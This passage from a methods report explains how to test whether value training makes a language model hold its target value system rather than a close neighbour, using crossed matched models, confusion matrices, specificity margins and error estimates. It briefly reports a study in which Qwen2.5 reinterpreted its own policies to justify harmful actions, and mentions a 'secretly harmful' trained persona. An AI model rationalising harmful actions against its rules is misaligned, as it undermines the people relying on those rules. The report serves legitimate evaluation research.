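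With that many human labels, an evaluator may not need the judge for the final estimate. Lee and colleagues worked out when labels are better used to correct a judge than to measure the model directly. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of response, correction is better only if that accuracy exceeds about 85%, even in the most favourable case. Using 200 labelled responses to correct the judge with rates of 70% and 3% would leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, however many responses the judge read. Counting how many of those 200 responses express universalism would give a margin of about 6 points. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on people's preferences between chatbots was good enough to beat direct counting, although GPT-4.1-mini was on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval.

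## Training a matched model for each neighbouring value system

Once the questions and the judge can distinguish a target value system from its neighbours, the evaluator can train models to compare. In a *crossed design*, the evaluator trains one model on the target and a separate model on each neighbour, then gives every model every test. All of them start from the same base model and learn from equal amounts of data, in the same style and from the same teacher (the person or model that supplies the training answers). Any difference between them then most likely comes from the value system in the data.

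### Separating the specific effect from the shared rise

Suppose a developer trains one model on value system A and another on a close neighbour, B. Test A measures how often a model gives A's answers, and test B how often it gives B's. The tests share some questions, so a model that learns either value system will improve on both.

| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 40 |
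| Trained on A | 70 | 62 |
| Trained on B | 60 | 72 |

The A-trained model rose by 30 points on test A, which looks like success. But it also rose by 22 on test B, and the B-trained model rose by 20 on test A without seeing a single example of A. The *interaction* measures how much the scores depend on the match between training and test:

(70 − 62) − (60 − 72) = 8 + 12 = 20

Comparing one model's two scores cancels anything that raised both equally, such as a greater willingness to answer, and comparing the two models cancels anything that made one test easier for both models. The baseline also cancels, so the rises over baseline give the same result as the scores: (30 − 22) − (20 − 32) = 20.

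The interaction adds up the effects in two models, so the part of the rise specific to the value system learned is 10 points per model. On average, the models' scores rose by 31 points on their own test and 21 on the other, so about two-thirds of the rise on a model's own test did not depend on which of the two value systems it learned.

The same interaction can come from very different scores. If the A-trained model scored 70 on both tests and the B-trained model scored 50 and 70, the interaction would still be 20, although the A-trained model had gained 30 points on both. The evaluator should therefore report all four scores. The interaction also combines the errors of all four. With 100 questions per test and independent errors, its 95% margin is about 18 points, so a result of 20 would be barely distinguishable from zero. With 400 questions, the margin is about 9.

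### What each match rules out

The matched models need the same base model because some models take on characters more readily than others. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) used a classifier to identify which persona a model was playing from its posts and comments. The classifier was right 50.8% of the time for Gemma, 22 times chance, and was least accurate for Qwen. If a developer taught A to Gemma and B to Qwen, A might seem better learned regardless of the data.

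Matching the amount of data keeps the effect of extra detail from being mistaken for an effect of values. Li and colleagues, who ran the cheese experiment described earlier, also tested whether a specification works better when it explains the values behind its rules. They compared three specifications with the same five rules, using equal amounts of training data. The first had only the rules, the second added explanations, and the third was as long as the second but had more detailed rules instead of explanations. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own policies to justify harmful actions at a rate of 20% with the bare rules, 2% with explanations and 12% with detailed rules. Added detail alone therefore lowered the rate by 8 percentage points, and without the third specification, the full 18-point drop would have been credited to the explanations.

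The models should also learn from the same questions, so that only the answers differ. Graham and colleagues had Claude write the three versions of each economics answer in a single call, which kept the topics identical. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, matched the amount of data but not the questions. It took 4,000 pairs of responses for each of 49 values from six public collections, and used each pair for only one value. The examples for giving useful medical guidance probably cover different topics from those for engaging with dark fiction, so some of the difference between the models trained on them may come from the topics.

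Style is harder to match than quantity, because a pattern can be invisible in any single example. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash when to act on its own initiative. Many of their examples showed the model asking the user to clarify a vague request, and the trained model then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". To find such patterns, they had a language model look for recurring features in batches of the data, merged the ones that appeared more than once, and counted them in a larger sample.

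They then removed the examples that opened by validating the user's emotions and trained the model again. The share of its responses that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on a test of whether it confirmed users' delusions hardly changed. A judge that associates validation with compassion could interpret this drop as a change in values. An evaluator with two matched datasets should therefore count the same patterns in both before training.

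The teacher should be the same for every value system and preferably come from a different model family than the student. Earlier research found that a teacher can pass traits to a student through seemingly unrelated text when the two share a base model. Graham and colleagues cite this risk as a reason for using Claude to teach GPT-4.1.

The training method can affect comparisons between a target model and its neighbours. Liu and colleagues trained four base models in two ways, by preference training on the public pairs and by fine-tuning on synthetic conversations, and recorded how training on each value changed the others. The patterns had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between different base models trained the same way, but only 0.58 to 0.69 when the training method differed, even for the same base model. The data differed along with the method, so either could be responsible. Still,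 an evaluator who trains the target one way and its neighbours another could mistake the resulting difference for specificity.

Any later training must also be the same for every model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares different kinds of pretraining and gives every model the same fine-tuning afterwards, so that any final differences can be attributed to pretraining. Further training may shrink or erase these differences. In the animal-welfare experiment by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, the advantage of training on documents had nearly vanished after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after training in reasoning. If the developer plans more training before release, the crossed test should come after that training.

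Two training runs on identical data can give different results, because the order of the examples and other details are random. Training each model several times with different random seeds shows how large these differences are.

### Why a neutral control is still necessary

The interaction measures how much of the rise is specific, but it doesn't identify the source of the rest. The two models in the first example may have moved toward something that A and B share, or they may have become better at answering questions in the test's format. A model trained on neutral data in the same format can help separate these explanations.

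Suppose the neutral model rises from 40 to 55 on both tests. The A-trained model, also starting from 40, reaches 70 on test A and 62 on test B, and the B-trained model reaches 60 and 72. The A- and B-trained models then gain an average of 21 points on the neighbour's test, with 15 coming from fine-tuning in general and 6 from a cluster shift. If the neutral model had stayed at 40, all 21 points would come from a cluster shift. The interaction is 20 in both cases.

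Neutral data can be hard to find. The "balanced" economics answers, for example, moved GPT-4.1 to the right politically. One option is to have the same teacher model answer the same questions with no value in its instructions, though its answers will still reflect its own values. Another is to use unrelated tasks in the same format.

Liu and colleagues used tasks unrelated to their 66 values to prepare the starting models for preference training. They sampled about 50,000 instruction-following examples, had a language model remove any that touched on one of the values, and kept 19,748 of the rest. This prevented the starting models from learning those values in advance. But only the value-trained models went through preference training, so the measured rises still include any general effect of that training.

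### Forty-nine trained values and 66 tests

Liu and colleagues tested each of their 49 models on all 66 values. They measured a rise as the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed, so a rise from 60% to 70% counts as 0.25. They divided a fall by the starting score, so a fall from 60% to 45% counts as −0.25. After preference training in Qwen3 8B, the trained value rose by an average of 0.33, and the other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18.

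The side effects were therefore a little over half as large as the intended effect. Without the separate rule for falls, they would have averaged 0.38 and seemed larger than the intended effect, because dividing a fall from a high starting score by the small gap between that score and 100% gives a huge number. The lowest result calculated this way was −6.2, which a fall from 95% to 64% would produce. In plain differences between scores, the averages were 0.17 and 0.10.

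These averages can't show whether a model learned its target rather than a close neighbour, because most of the other 65 values are not close to the target. A model could leave 60 values almost unchanged and still move as far toward the nearest one as toward its target. Random error also raises the average change, because the average ignores the direction of each change. To make a claim about a particular neighbour, the evaluator needs the four scores for that pair.

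Moral theories can be crossed in the same way, with far fewer models. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes four models trained on consequentialist, duty-based, virtue-based and subordinate principles. All four were trained on the same prompts about harassment, with the same model as critic, so neither the topic nor the critic can explain differences between them. Each model then responded to statements typical of every theory, such as one about making as many people as possible happy. But these theories are far apart, so telling them apart would not show that the method can distinguish utilitarianism from prioritarianism.

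### The same cheese chats with two explanations

In the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same chats. The models differed only in the documents used in an earlier training stage, called *model spec midtraining*. One model's documents explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American culture. The researchers trained each model with four random seeds. They also trained versions on the documents and then on general instruction data alone, without the cheese chats.

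Each model took on the value from its own documents, and the versions without the cheese chats expressed that value less strongly. So the documents determined which value the models drew from the chats.

For this experiment, Li and colleagues describe each model's results on its own value, which in the notation of the first example are the A-trained model's score on test A and the B-trained model's score on test B. Calculating the interaction also requires the other two scores, which measure how pro-American the affordability model became and how much the pro-America model came to prefer cheap things. If the pro-America model had shifted toward cheaper fashion almost as much as the affordability model did, the choice of documents would have affected the result much less than the two separate rises suggest.

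Even a large interaction would not settle the harder case of similar values, because these two have little in common apart from the chats. A stricter version would keep the cheese chats but use two specifications with closer values, such as making good things available to everyone and avoiding waste.

### Eleven personas and about 150 traits

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) came closer to this harder case in *Open Character Training*, because two of the characters they trained are similar. They wrote 11 assistant personas, from humorous to secretly harmful, each as about ten first-person statements. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, and they used preference training to make a smaller model favour those answers over its own. The smaller model then generated 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and they trained it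 on those too. They used the same steps for every persona in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, although some prompts were specific to the persona.

To measure the change in character, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and not to reveal which. The model answered an ordinary user request, and a judge decided which trait it had adopted. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, the researchers calculated Elo scores. A trait gains points when the model prefers it to another, and gains more if the other trait has a high score.

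Training the three base models on the "loving" persona raised the average rank correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The training evidently moved the models toward a similar character, but teaching them only general kindness would also have made them converge. If the training taught the loving persona specifically, a Llama trained on it should rank the traits more like a Qwen trained on it than like a Llama trained on a similar persona.

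The obvious persona to compare with the loving one is "flourishing", which tells hard truths and puts the flourishing of humanity first. The loving persona cares deeply for all living beings and validates people's feelings. Training Llama on either persona made it less likely to choose traits such as arrogance. The flourishing model became more focused on ethics and less sycophantic, while the loving model became more contemplative and gentle.

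Maiya and colleagues base this comparison on charts of the five traits that rose most and the five that fell most for each persona, and do not calculate an overall difference. An evaluator could subtract one persona's change in each trait from the other's, for all three base models and the researchers' three wordings of the instruction. A difference in the same direction across all nine comparisons would be much better evidence than a chart for one model. The judge should also be a different model from the teacher, because GLM 4.5 Air filled both roles and may recognise its own way of expressing a trait.

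Maiya and colleagues also tested whether the personas persisted when the model was told to drop them. For each base model, they trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas a response expressed, then added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 prompts. Models that had their persona only from a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant, while the trained models had the highest average scores.

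In another test, the original model answered first, and the trained model then responded to the user's follow-up, "Tell me more". The classifier's average F1 score was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a persona's responses that the classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct.

Most of the personas are easy to tell apart, so a high average can hide confusion between the two similar ones, flourishing and loving. If the classifier made no mistakes on the other nine, it could mislabel about 27% of the responses from each of these two as the other and still average 0.95. Qwen's average of 0.86 is low enough that the classifier might not have been able to separate the two at all. Only the full table of scores would show which mistakes it made.

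The classifier could also have relied on tone. Maiya and colleagues say that their training changes the manner of responses more than the content, and in their example about buying steroids, all the personas refuse, but in different styles. A better test of values would require each persona to make a decision. Suppose a user wants to leave a job to finish a novel and shares a weak first chapter. The flourishing persona should advise against leaving, while the loving one might encourage it.

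### What a matched set costs

Training a target, three neighbours and a neutral control with three seeds each takes 15 runs. A test of one target can be far smaller than the study by Liu and colleagues, who trained 460 single-value models across four base models. Graham and colleagues changed GPT-4.1 noticeably with 200 answers. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained models on 594 short descriptions of Schwartz's ten values, or about 60 per value. Maiya and colleagues have released all their trained models, so anyone can compare the flourishing and loving models without training any.

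The amount of work also depends on the training method. Google DeepMind's researchers spent many weeks of staff time on midtraining before it gave positive results, while fine-tuning on chats worked more reliably. An evaluator who is free to choose should therefore fine-tune on chats. But if the developer used midtraining for the target, the evaluator has to midtrain the neighbours too.

For a very large model, even 15 runs may be too expensive. The evaluator could run the crossed test on a smaller model first, since Liu and colleagues found similar side effects in models of 7 to 8 billion and 30 to 32 billion parameters when the training method was the same. This is a reasonable way to identify which neighbours are likely to cause problems. It can't confirm that the large model learned its target, because side effects can rank similarly in both models but differ greatly in size.

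### Prompted twins

The easiest substitute is a set of *prompted twins*, copies of one model whose system prompts describe different value systems. They need no training data and take minutes to set up. But prompting can produce a different result from training, as the few-shot comparison with right-leaning economics showed, and Arora and colleagues found that base models hardly respond to such prompts.

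The two methods also work partly through different mechanisms inside a model. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) had models answer real user queries with and without a prompt to prioritise a value. In each condition, they subtracted the average activations for responses that didn't express the value from the average for those that did. The two resulting directions overlapped only partly. The part specific to prompting made models follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation, while the part specific to unprompted responses made the wording more varied. This is indirect evidence about deliberately training a model on one value, because the unprompted values came from the models' ordinary training.

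Prompted twins may also be unrealistically easy to separate, because prompts can lead a model to exaggerate. Exaggerated versions of universalism and benevolence differ more than two sensible assistants with those values would. When a judge compared how coherent the in-character responses were, Maiya and colleagues' trained models beat the prompted ones 89% of the time for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma.

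It is riskier still to mix the two methods by training a model on the target and then prompting that same model to act as each neighbour. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training changes how strongly a model responds to persona prompts. The average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size, depending on the model. The change also varied by attribute. In OLMo 3, fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of personal attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Any gap between a trained target and a prompted neighbour could therefore come from the difference in method.

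Prompted twins are most useful before training, as a check on the questions and the judge. If the judge can't tell the twins apart even when the prompts exaggerate their values, it is unlikely to do better with trained models. The evaluator can then fix the test before paying for training runs.

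## Scoring the results as a confusion matrix

Testing several matched models produces thousands of answers, which the evaluator needs to summarise in a way that distinguishes the target value system from its neighbours. A *confusion matrix* does this in a table, with the intended value system in the rows and the one identified from behaviour in the columns. Diagonal entries count the successes, and the other entries show which value system a model seemed to hold instead.

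### Filling in the table

Each entry is the number of answer sets in that cell, where a set is all of a model's answers from one run through the questions. Suppose there are 20 questions based on the welfare example. Ten are like question 1, where the utilitarian picks Y and the other two views pick X. Ten are like question 2, where only the maximin follower picks X. In one run, a model picks X on nine of the first ten and Y on eight of the second ten. Its answers match the prioritarian's on 17 questions, the maximin follower's on 11 and the utilitarian's on 9, so the evaluator counts the set as prioritarian.

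Counting matches is enough here because every question is equally informative. If some questions separate the views better than others, the evaluator can add up log-likelihood ratios instead.

Some sets fit no view well, so the table needs a "none of these" column. The evaluator could assign a set to its best match only if at least 15 of the 20 answers agree with that view. Someone who follows a view on 90% of questions would reach 15 in about 99% of runs. A model that guesses would reach 15 for one of the three views in about 6% of runs. The model in the welfare example always picks Y on the first kind of question and X on the second. It matches two views on ten questions each and the prioritarian view on none, so all its sets go in the "none of these" column. The evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing any results.

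The table shows invented results for three matched models, with 100 sets each.

| Trained on | Utilitarian | Prioritarian | Maximin | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 80 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Prioritarianism | 12 | 65 | 15 | 8 |
| Maximin | 5 | 25 | 62 | 8 |

### Recall, precision and chance

*Recall* is calculated along a row:

recall = sets identified as the intended value system / all sets from that model

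The prioritarian model has a recall of 65%. *Precision* is calculated down a column:

precision = sets from the model trained on a value system / all sets identified as that value system

The prioritarian column holds 98 sets, of which 65 come from the prioritarian model, so its precision is 66%.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) explains that precision depends on how many sets the evaluator collects from each model. If the evaluator collected 300 sets from the maximin model instead of 100, and the model behaved the same way, the prioritarian column total would grow to 148 and its precision would fall to 44%, but recall would not change. The evaluator should therefore collect the same number of sets from each model or convert each row to percentages before calculating precision. Opitz puts the identified classes in rows, while this report puts them in columns,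 so readers need to check the labels before comparing tables.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average recall across the rows, here (80 + 65 + 62) / 3 = 69%. A procedure that assigned labels without looking at the answers would average 1/n for n value systems, even if it strongly favoured one label. This *chance level* is 33% for three value systems, or 31% if the procedure also labelled 8% of the sets "none".

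A test can beat chance without being able to tell similar value systems apart. If it always recognised the utilitarian model but could only guess between the other two, its recalls would be 100%, 50% and 50%, giving a balanced accuracy of 67%, almost as high as the 69% in the table.

The average recall can also favour an uneven result. Opitz describes a contest to sort tweets as positive, negative or neutral, where one joint winner had recalls of 88%, 51% and 65%. The fifth-place system had recalls of 70%, 64% and 67%, but its average was about one point lower. Reporting every recall is easy when there are only a few value systems.

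A further measure is the share of errors that fall on neighbours:

neighbour share = sets identified as a neighbour / all sets not identified as the intended value system

For the maximin model, the prioritarian view is the close neighbour and utilitarianism is the distant one. Of the model's 38 errors, 25 (66%) fall in the prioritarian column, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong columns.

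The share of mistakes that fall on closely related models can rise even as the test improves. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, trained a classifier to tell which of 51 language models had written a list of 294 numbers chosen "by first instinct". With one list per decision, it was wrong 7.3% of the time, and 67% of its mistakes named another model from the same developer. With five lists, it was wrong 2.6% of the time, and all of its mistakes named another model from the same developer. The share rose from 67% to 100%, but the rate of such mistakes fell from 4.9% to 2.6% of all decisions. Evaluators should report both.

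### Lift and specificity margin

None of these measures takes account of where the model started. The *lift* of a value system is the rise over the baseline in how often the evaluator identifies it, and the *specificity margin* compares the target with its strongest rival:

lift(v) = share of sets identified as v after training − share identified as v at baseline

specificity margin = lift(target) − largest lift of any neighbour

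Suppose a developer wants a prioritarian model and tries two training methods. The table gives the results for 100 sets of answers from the baseline and from each trained model. Model 2 is the prioritarian model from the matrix above.

| | Utilitarian | Prioritarian | Maximin | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Model 1 | 15 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 12 | 65 | 15 | 8 |
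| Lift, model 1 | −45 | +25 | +25 | −5 |
| Lift, model 2 | −48 | +50 | 0 | −2 |

Model 1 has a target lift of 25 points, but maximin also rose by 25, so its specificity margin is 0. The first method taught the model to favour the worse-off person, but not by how much. Model 2 has a target lift of 50 and a margin of 50, because maximin did not rise. Comparing only the prioritarian column with the baseline would make both methods look successful, with the second merely more effective.

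The margin measures change from the baseline, so it can be high even when the trained model still favors the wrong value system. For example, if the target is prioritarianism and training raises its share of sets from 15% to 40%, while maximin falls from 70% to 45% and utilitarianism stays the same, the target lift and the margin are both 25 percentage points. The model still follows maximin more often than prioritarianism, so the full row has to appear next to the margin.

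Real models can also move further toward one target but end closer to another. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven models system prompts describing political characters and placed their answers on scales from 0 to 100. The hardline free-market prompt moved the models by 52 points on average, and the revolutionary left-wing prompt moved them by 38. But the models ended 11 points from the free-market extreme and only 8 from the left-wing one. Most had started on the left, so they had further to move to the right. An evaluator who reported only the movement could conclude that these models are easier to steer to the right.

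### What the errors look like

Four kinds of problem can produce the same balanced accuracy, which is 60% in every row of the next table. Each cell lists the percentages identified as utilitarian, prioritarian, maximin and none, in that order.

| Pattern | Utilitarian model | Prioritarian model | Maximin model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way confusion | 80, 5, 5, 10 | 5, 50, 40, 5 | 5, 40, 50, 5 |
| One-way collapse | 80, 5, 5, 10 | 5, 85, 5, 5 | 5, 75, 15, 5 |
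| Diffuse error | 60, 13, 13, 14 | 13, 60, 13, 14 | 13, 13, 60, 14 |
| Attracting column | 45, 45, 5, 5 | 5, 90, 0, 5 | 5, 45, 45, 5 |

In a two-way confusion, the evaluator often mistakes each model for the other. Either training gave both models much the same outlook, or the questions and the judge are too weak to separate them. If the evaluator also confuses prompted twins, the test is probably at fault.

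In a one-way collapse, training on maximin produces a prioritarian model, while training on prioritarianism works as intended. The maximin examples may have contained too few cases where a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweighs a large gain for someone else. A judge that makes the same mistake in one direction, as many models did in the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, would produce the same pattern, so the evaluator should correct for the judge's errors before attributing the collapse to the training data.

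Errors spread across many columns suggest noise, which longer sets of answers should reduce. In the number-guessing study, the classifier stopped confusing models from different developers once it had four lists, but it still sometimes confused closely related models. An evaluator can check for noise by doubling the number of questions in each set. If the errors shrink in every column, they were mostly noise, but any that stay in one neighbour's column need another explanation.

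When the judge assigns sets from every row to the same column, the reason can usually be found in the baseline row. If the untrained model's sets also fall mostly in that column, training has not changed the other models enough. If they don't, the judge may be biased toward that label, which the shuffled null model described earlier can detect.

A judge can also favour an option because of its position in the list. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three decision models, which pick from a list and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the list held five identical copies of a correct option, two of the models picked the first copy in 76–98% of their answers. A judge with this bias would fill the column for whichever value came first in its instructions, so the evaluator should shuffle the list for every response. The identical copies also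 received unequal probabilities, with the highest between 17 and 79 percentage points above the lowest on average, so a judge's 90% for one value doesn't mean that a response contains little of another.

### Why the "none" column matters

Without a "none" column, sets that fit no view must still be assigned to one, and some are assigned to the target. Suppose a model is prioritarian in 40 of its 100 sets and guesses in the other 60. With the 15-match rule, the evaluator would identify about 41 sets as prioritarian. If every set had to be assigned to its best match, about a quarter of the guessed sets would also count as prioritarian, and the total would rise to about 55 solely because of the scoring rule.

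Psychologists met this problem when studying whether people everywhere recognise the same facial expressions. Participants usually had to choose from a list of emotions, which could create agreement where none existed. *The forced-choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions of emotion* (2001) added the option "none of these terms are correct". Agreement on the expected emotions stayed above chance, but the artificial agreement on wrong labels disappeared. Participants also chose "none" for unfamiliar expressions.

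A language model used as a judge may not use a "none of the above" option as sensibly. When Munot removed every correct option from the lists, the decision models still gave their choice an average probability of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and the dataset. After Munot added "none of the above", they chose it for 93–100% of the lists of unrelated options. But in human rights cases where no article of the convention had been violated, they chose it only 7–37% of the time. All ten articles listed in those cases were at least plausible. A judge may therefore reject opposite value systems easily but still assign an unlisted but similar one to the nearest column.

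The evaluator can test for this by leaving a known neighbour, such as maximin, off the list. If sets from the maximin model then go mostly to "none", that column works. If they go to the prioritarian view, an unlisted neighbour could inflate the target's lift in the same way.

### Mixtures and views in between

A model that is utilitarian in half of its sets and follows maximin in the other half picks X on 50% of the 20 questions. A perfectly prioritarian model also picks X on 50%, but it does so on all ten questions of the first kind and none of the second. A scale that only averages how often a model favours the worse-off person gives both models the same score. Averages on political scales can also hide such differences. Bućan and colleagues cite work by Aldahoul and others, who found that models with moderate average positions sometimes took extreme and opposite positions on particular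 topics.

Scoring whole sets of answers separates the switching model from both the prioritarian and a model that tosses a coin on each question. The switching model's row is 50, 0, 50, 0, the prioritarian's is 0, 100, 0, 0, and about 94% of the coin-tosser's sets go in the "none" column. Averages for each question would separate the switching model from the prioritarian but not from the coin-tosser, which also picks X about half the time on every question.

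The confusion matrix can still be ambiguous when a model's sets are split evenly between two columns. Model 1, with 40 prioritarian and 40 maximin sets, may switch between the two views from run to run. Or it may hold one steady view between them, such as a form of prioritarianism that gives more priority to the worse off than the square root does, so that small variations in its answers determine which view each set matches. The ten questions that separate the two views can help distinguish these cases. A model that switches picks X on nearly all of them in one set and nearly none in another, while a model with a steady view in between picks X on about five, and mostly the same five each time. The developer would fix switching by making the training more consistent, and a steady in-between view by adding examples near the boundary between the two views.

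### Other ways to score a shift

A confusion matrix reduces each set of answers to a single label, so it doesn't show how close the decision was. Three alternatives keep some of that information but lose something else.

The first treats a shift as an arrow and splits it into an intended part and a sideways part. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) did this for models that rewrite texts. They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so each text became a point with four coordinates. If d is the arrow from the original text to the requested one, and m is the arrow from the original to the model's version, then

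miscalibration = |length of d − part of m along d| / length of d

sideways share = part of m at right angles to d / length of m

Chang and colleagues call the second quantity *orthogonality*.

For the welfare example, the two coordinates can be the prioritarian and maximin shares. The developer wants to raise the prioritarian share by, say, 70 points and leave the maximin share alone. Model 1 moved 25 points on each coordinate, so its miscalibration is (70 − 25) / 70 = 0.64 and its sideways share is 25 / √(25² + 25²) = 0.71. Model 2 has a miscalibration of 0.29 and a sideways share of 0. Model 1's sideways share happens to be close to the median of 0.718 that Chang and colleagues found for Llama 3.3 70B. That model's typical rewrite changed the text about as much in unrequested directions as in the requested one.

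Both the sideways share and miscalibration are necessary, because a model can get a perfect sideways share by leaving the text unchanged. Before further training, a smaller Llama model copied the original text for 13.2% of the prompts. When Chang and colleagues trained it with a reward only for avoiding sideways movement, its average sideways share fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but its miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. With a reward only for calibration, miscalibration fell to 0.542, but the sideways share rose to 0.366.

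Even together, they don't show which neighbour the model moved toward. They also penalise a fall in the maximin share as much as an equal rise, although only the rise suggests a cluster shift. They depend on the choice of coordinates too. If utilitarianism had been a third coordinate with no requested change, its necessary fall would have counted as a side effect.

In rank-based scoring, a judge ranks several texts by how strongly they express a value, instead of rating each one. In *VALUEFLOW*, judges ranked each text against others, and a statistical model converted the rankings into scores from −10 to 10. With this method, different judges disagreed on 29% of texts about whether the text supported or opposed a value, compared with 48% with direct ratings. Agreement with human labels on which of two texts expressed a value more strongly rose from 77.4% to 84.2%.

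But if an evaluator reports only the order of the value systems, readers can't see how far apart they are. Model 2 ranks prioritarian first, maximin second and utilitarian third. A model with shares of 15, 41, 39 and 5 has the same ranking, although its first choice leads by 2 points instead of 50. The scores in *VALUEFLOW* preserve distances, but each one covers a single value. A high score for the target gives no information about a neighbour unless the judge also ranks the same response for that neighbour.

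Distance-weighted scores give partial credit for near misses. If a set identified as utilitarian or maximin earns half a point for a prioritarian target, the baseline scores 52.5, model 1 scores 67.5 and model 2 scores 78.5. Model 1 now seems to have made more than half as much progress as model 2. A model that followed maximin every time would score 50, while one that was correctly prioritarian in 45% of its sets and fitted nothing in the rest would score only 45. This scoring suits a developer who would accept any view in the cluster, but it measures specificity poorly because it gives credit for the errors that the test is meant to find.

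### How certain the margin is

If every set of answers were independent, the variance of the specificity margin for one chosen neighbour would be the sum, over the trained model and the baseline, of

(a + b − (a − b)²) / n

where a and b are the shares identified as the target and as that neighbour, and n is the number of sets. With 100 sets each, the margin for model 2 is 50 ± 18 points at the 95% level, and for model 1 it is 0 ± 21. The two models clearly differ, but model 1 could still have a modest real margin in either direction.

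Taking the largest lift among many neighbours biases the margin downward. Suppose five neighbours all have a true lift of zero, and each measured lift has an independent standard error of 5 points. The largest measured lift will be about 6 points on average, so the reported margin will be about 6 points too low on average.

The sets aren't fully independent either, because they all use the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger pool. Running the model again reduces the uncertainty from its varying answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

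Rewordings of one scenario also count for less than separate scenarios. *GYROval* cites a formula from survey research, the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here k is the number of related questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With 80 scenarios, five wordings of each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 400 questions give about as much information as 133 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test where many questions shared a passage.

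A *bootstrap* can handle all these sources of uncertainty together. The evaluator repeatedly builds a new dataset by drawing from the real one with replacement:

1. Draw training runs (random seeds) for each trained model.
2. Draw scenarios, keeping all the wordings of a scenario together and using the same scenarios for every model.
3. Draw responses to each question.
4. Assign the new sets to value systems, find the neighbour with the largest lift and calculate the margin.

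After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the margins gives an interval. Using the same scenarios for every model makes the comparison more precise, because a scenario that is unusually easy for one model is often easy for another. If two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, the variance of their difference is half what it would be if each model were tested on separate scenarios.

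The method is weak when there are few units to draw. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how models learn during training, drew sentence templates first and then items within each template. It had only three or four templates in each setting, so it also reported intervals that ignored the templates. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups. Few evaluators can afford 50 training runs, and with three runs, a bootstrap draws the same run three times in one round out of nine. Showing the margin for each run separately is more informative.

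The variation between training runs depends on the task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the differences between runs of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model were larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe. The study estimated that it would need about 11 runs per version to detect its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. In *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), models that find names in text mostly varied by less than one point between runs. A specificity margin of 50 points would be too large for either level of variation to explain, but a margin of 5 points from one run per value system may be due to chance.

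In a large matrix, some confusions can also look real by chance. Ten value systems can be confused with one another in 90 ways. If none of these confusions were real, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about 4.5 on average. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/90, the next with 0.05/89 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false findings among the confusions it flags.

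Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's correction to a published ranking of nine models on a 14,042-question test. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. The correction covered all 36 possible pairs because a ranking compares every model with every other. An evaluator who searches the whole matrix for the most striking confusion similarly has to correct for every cell, including those the report never mentions. A single comparison chosen in advance, such as the target against its closest neighbour, doesn't need this correction.

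### How many separating questions

Suppose a model gives the target's answer to 65% of the questions that separate the target from a neighbour. If it leaned toward neither view, the figure would be 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35))² / 0.15² ≈ 85

independent questions. This is far more than the six or so that can identify a view when 80% of its holders and 30% of a neighbour's would say yes, because a lean of 15 points is much weaker evidence per question.

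If the 50% is itself a measurement, such as the baseline's score, it is uncertain too, and the evaluator needs about 170 questions for each model. When both models answer the same questions and their answers have a correlation of 0.3, about 120 are enough. Using five wordings per scenario, with a design effect of 3, raises the requirement from 85 questions to about 255, or 51 scenarios. If the evaluator compares the target with nine neighbours and divides the 5% threshold by nine, each comparison needs about 140 independent questions instead of 85.

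### What to publish

Readers can check a claim of specificity, or recalculate it with another measure, if the report includes

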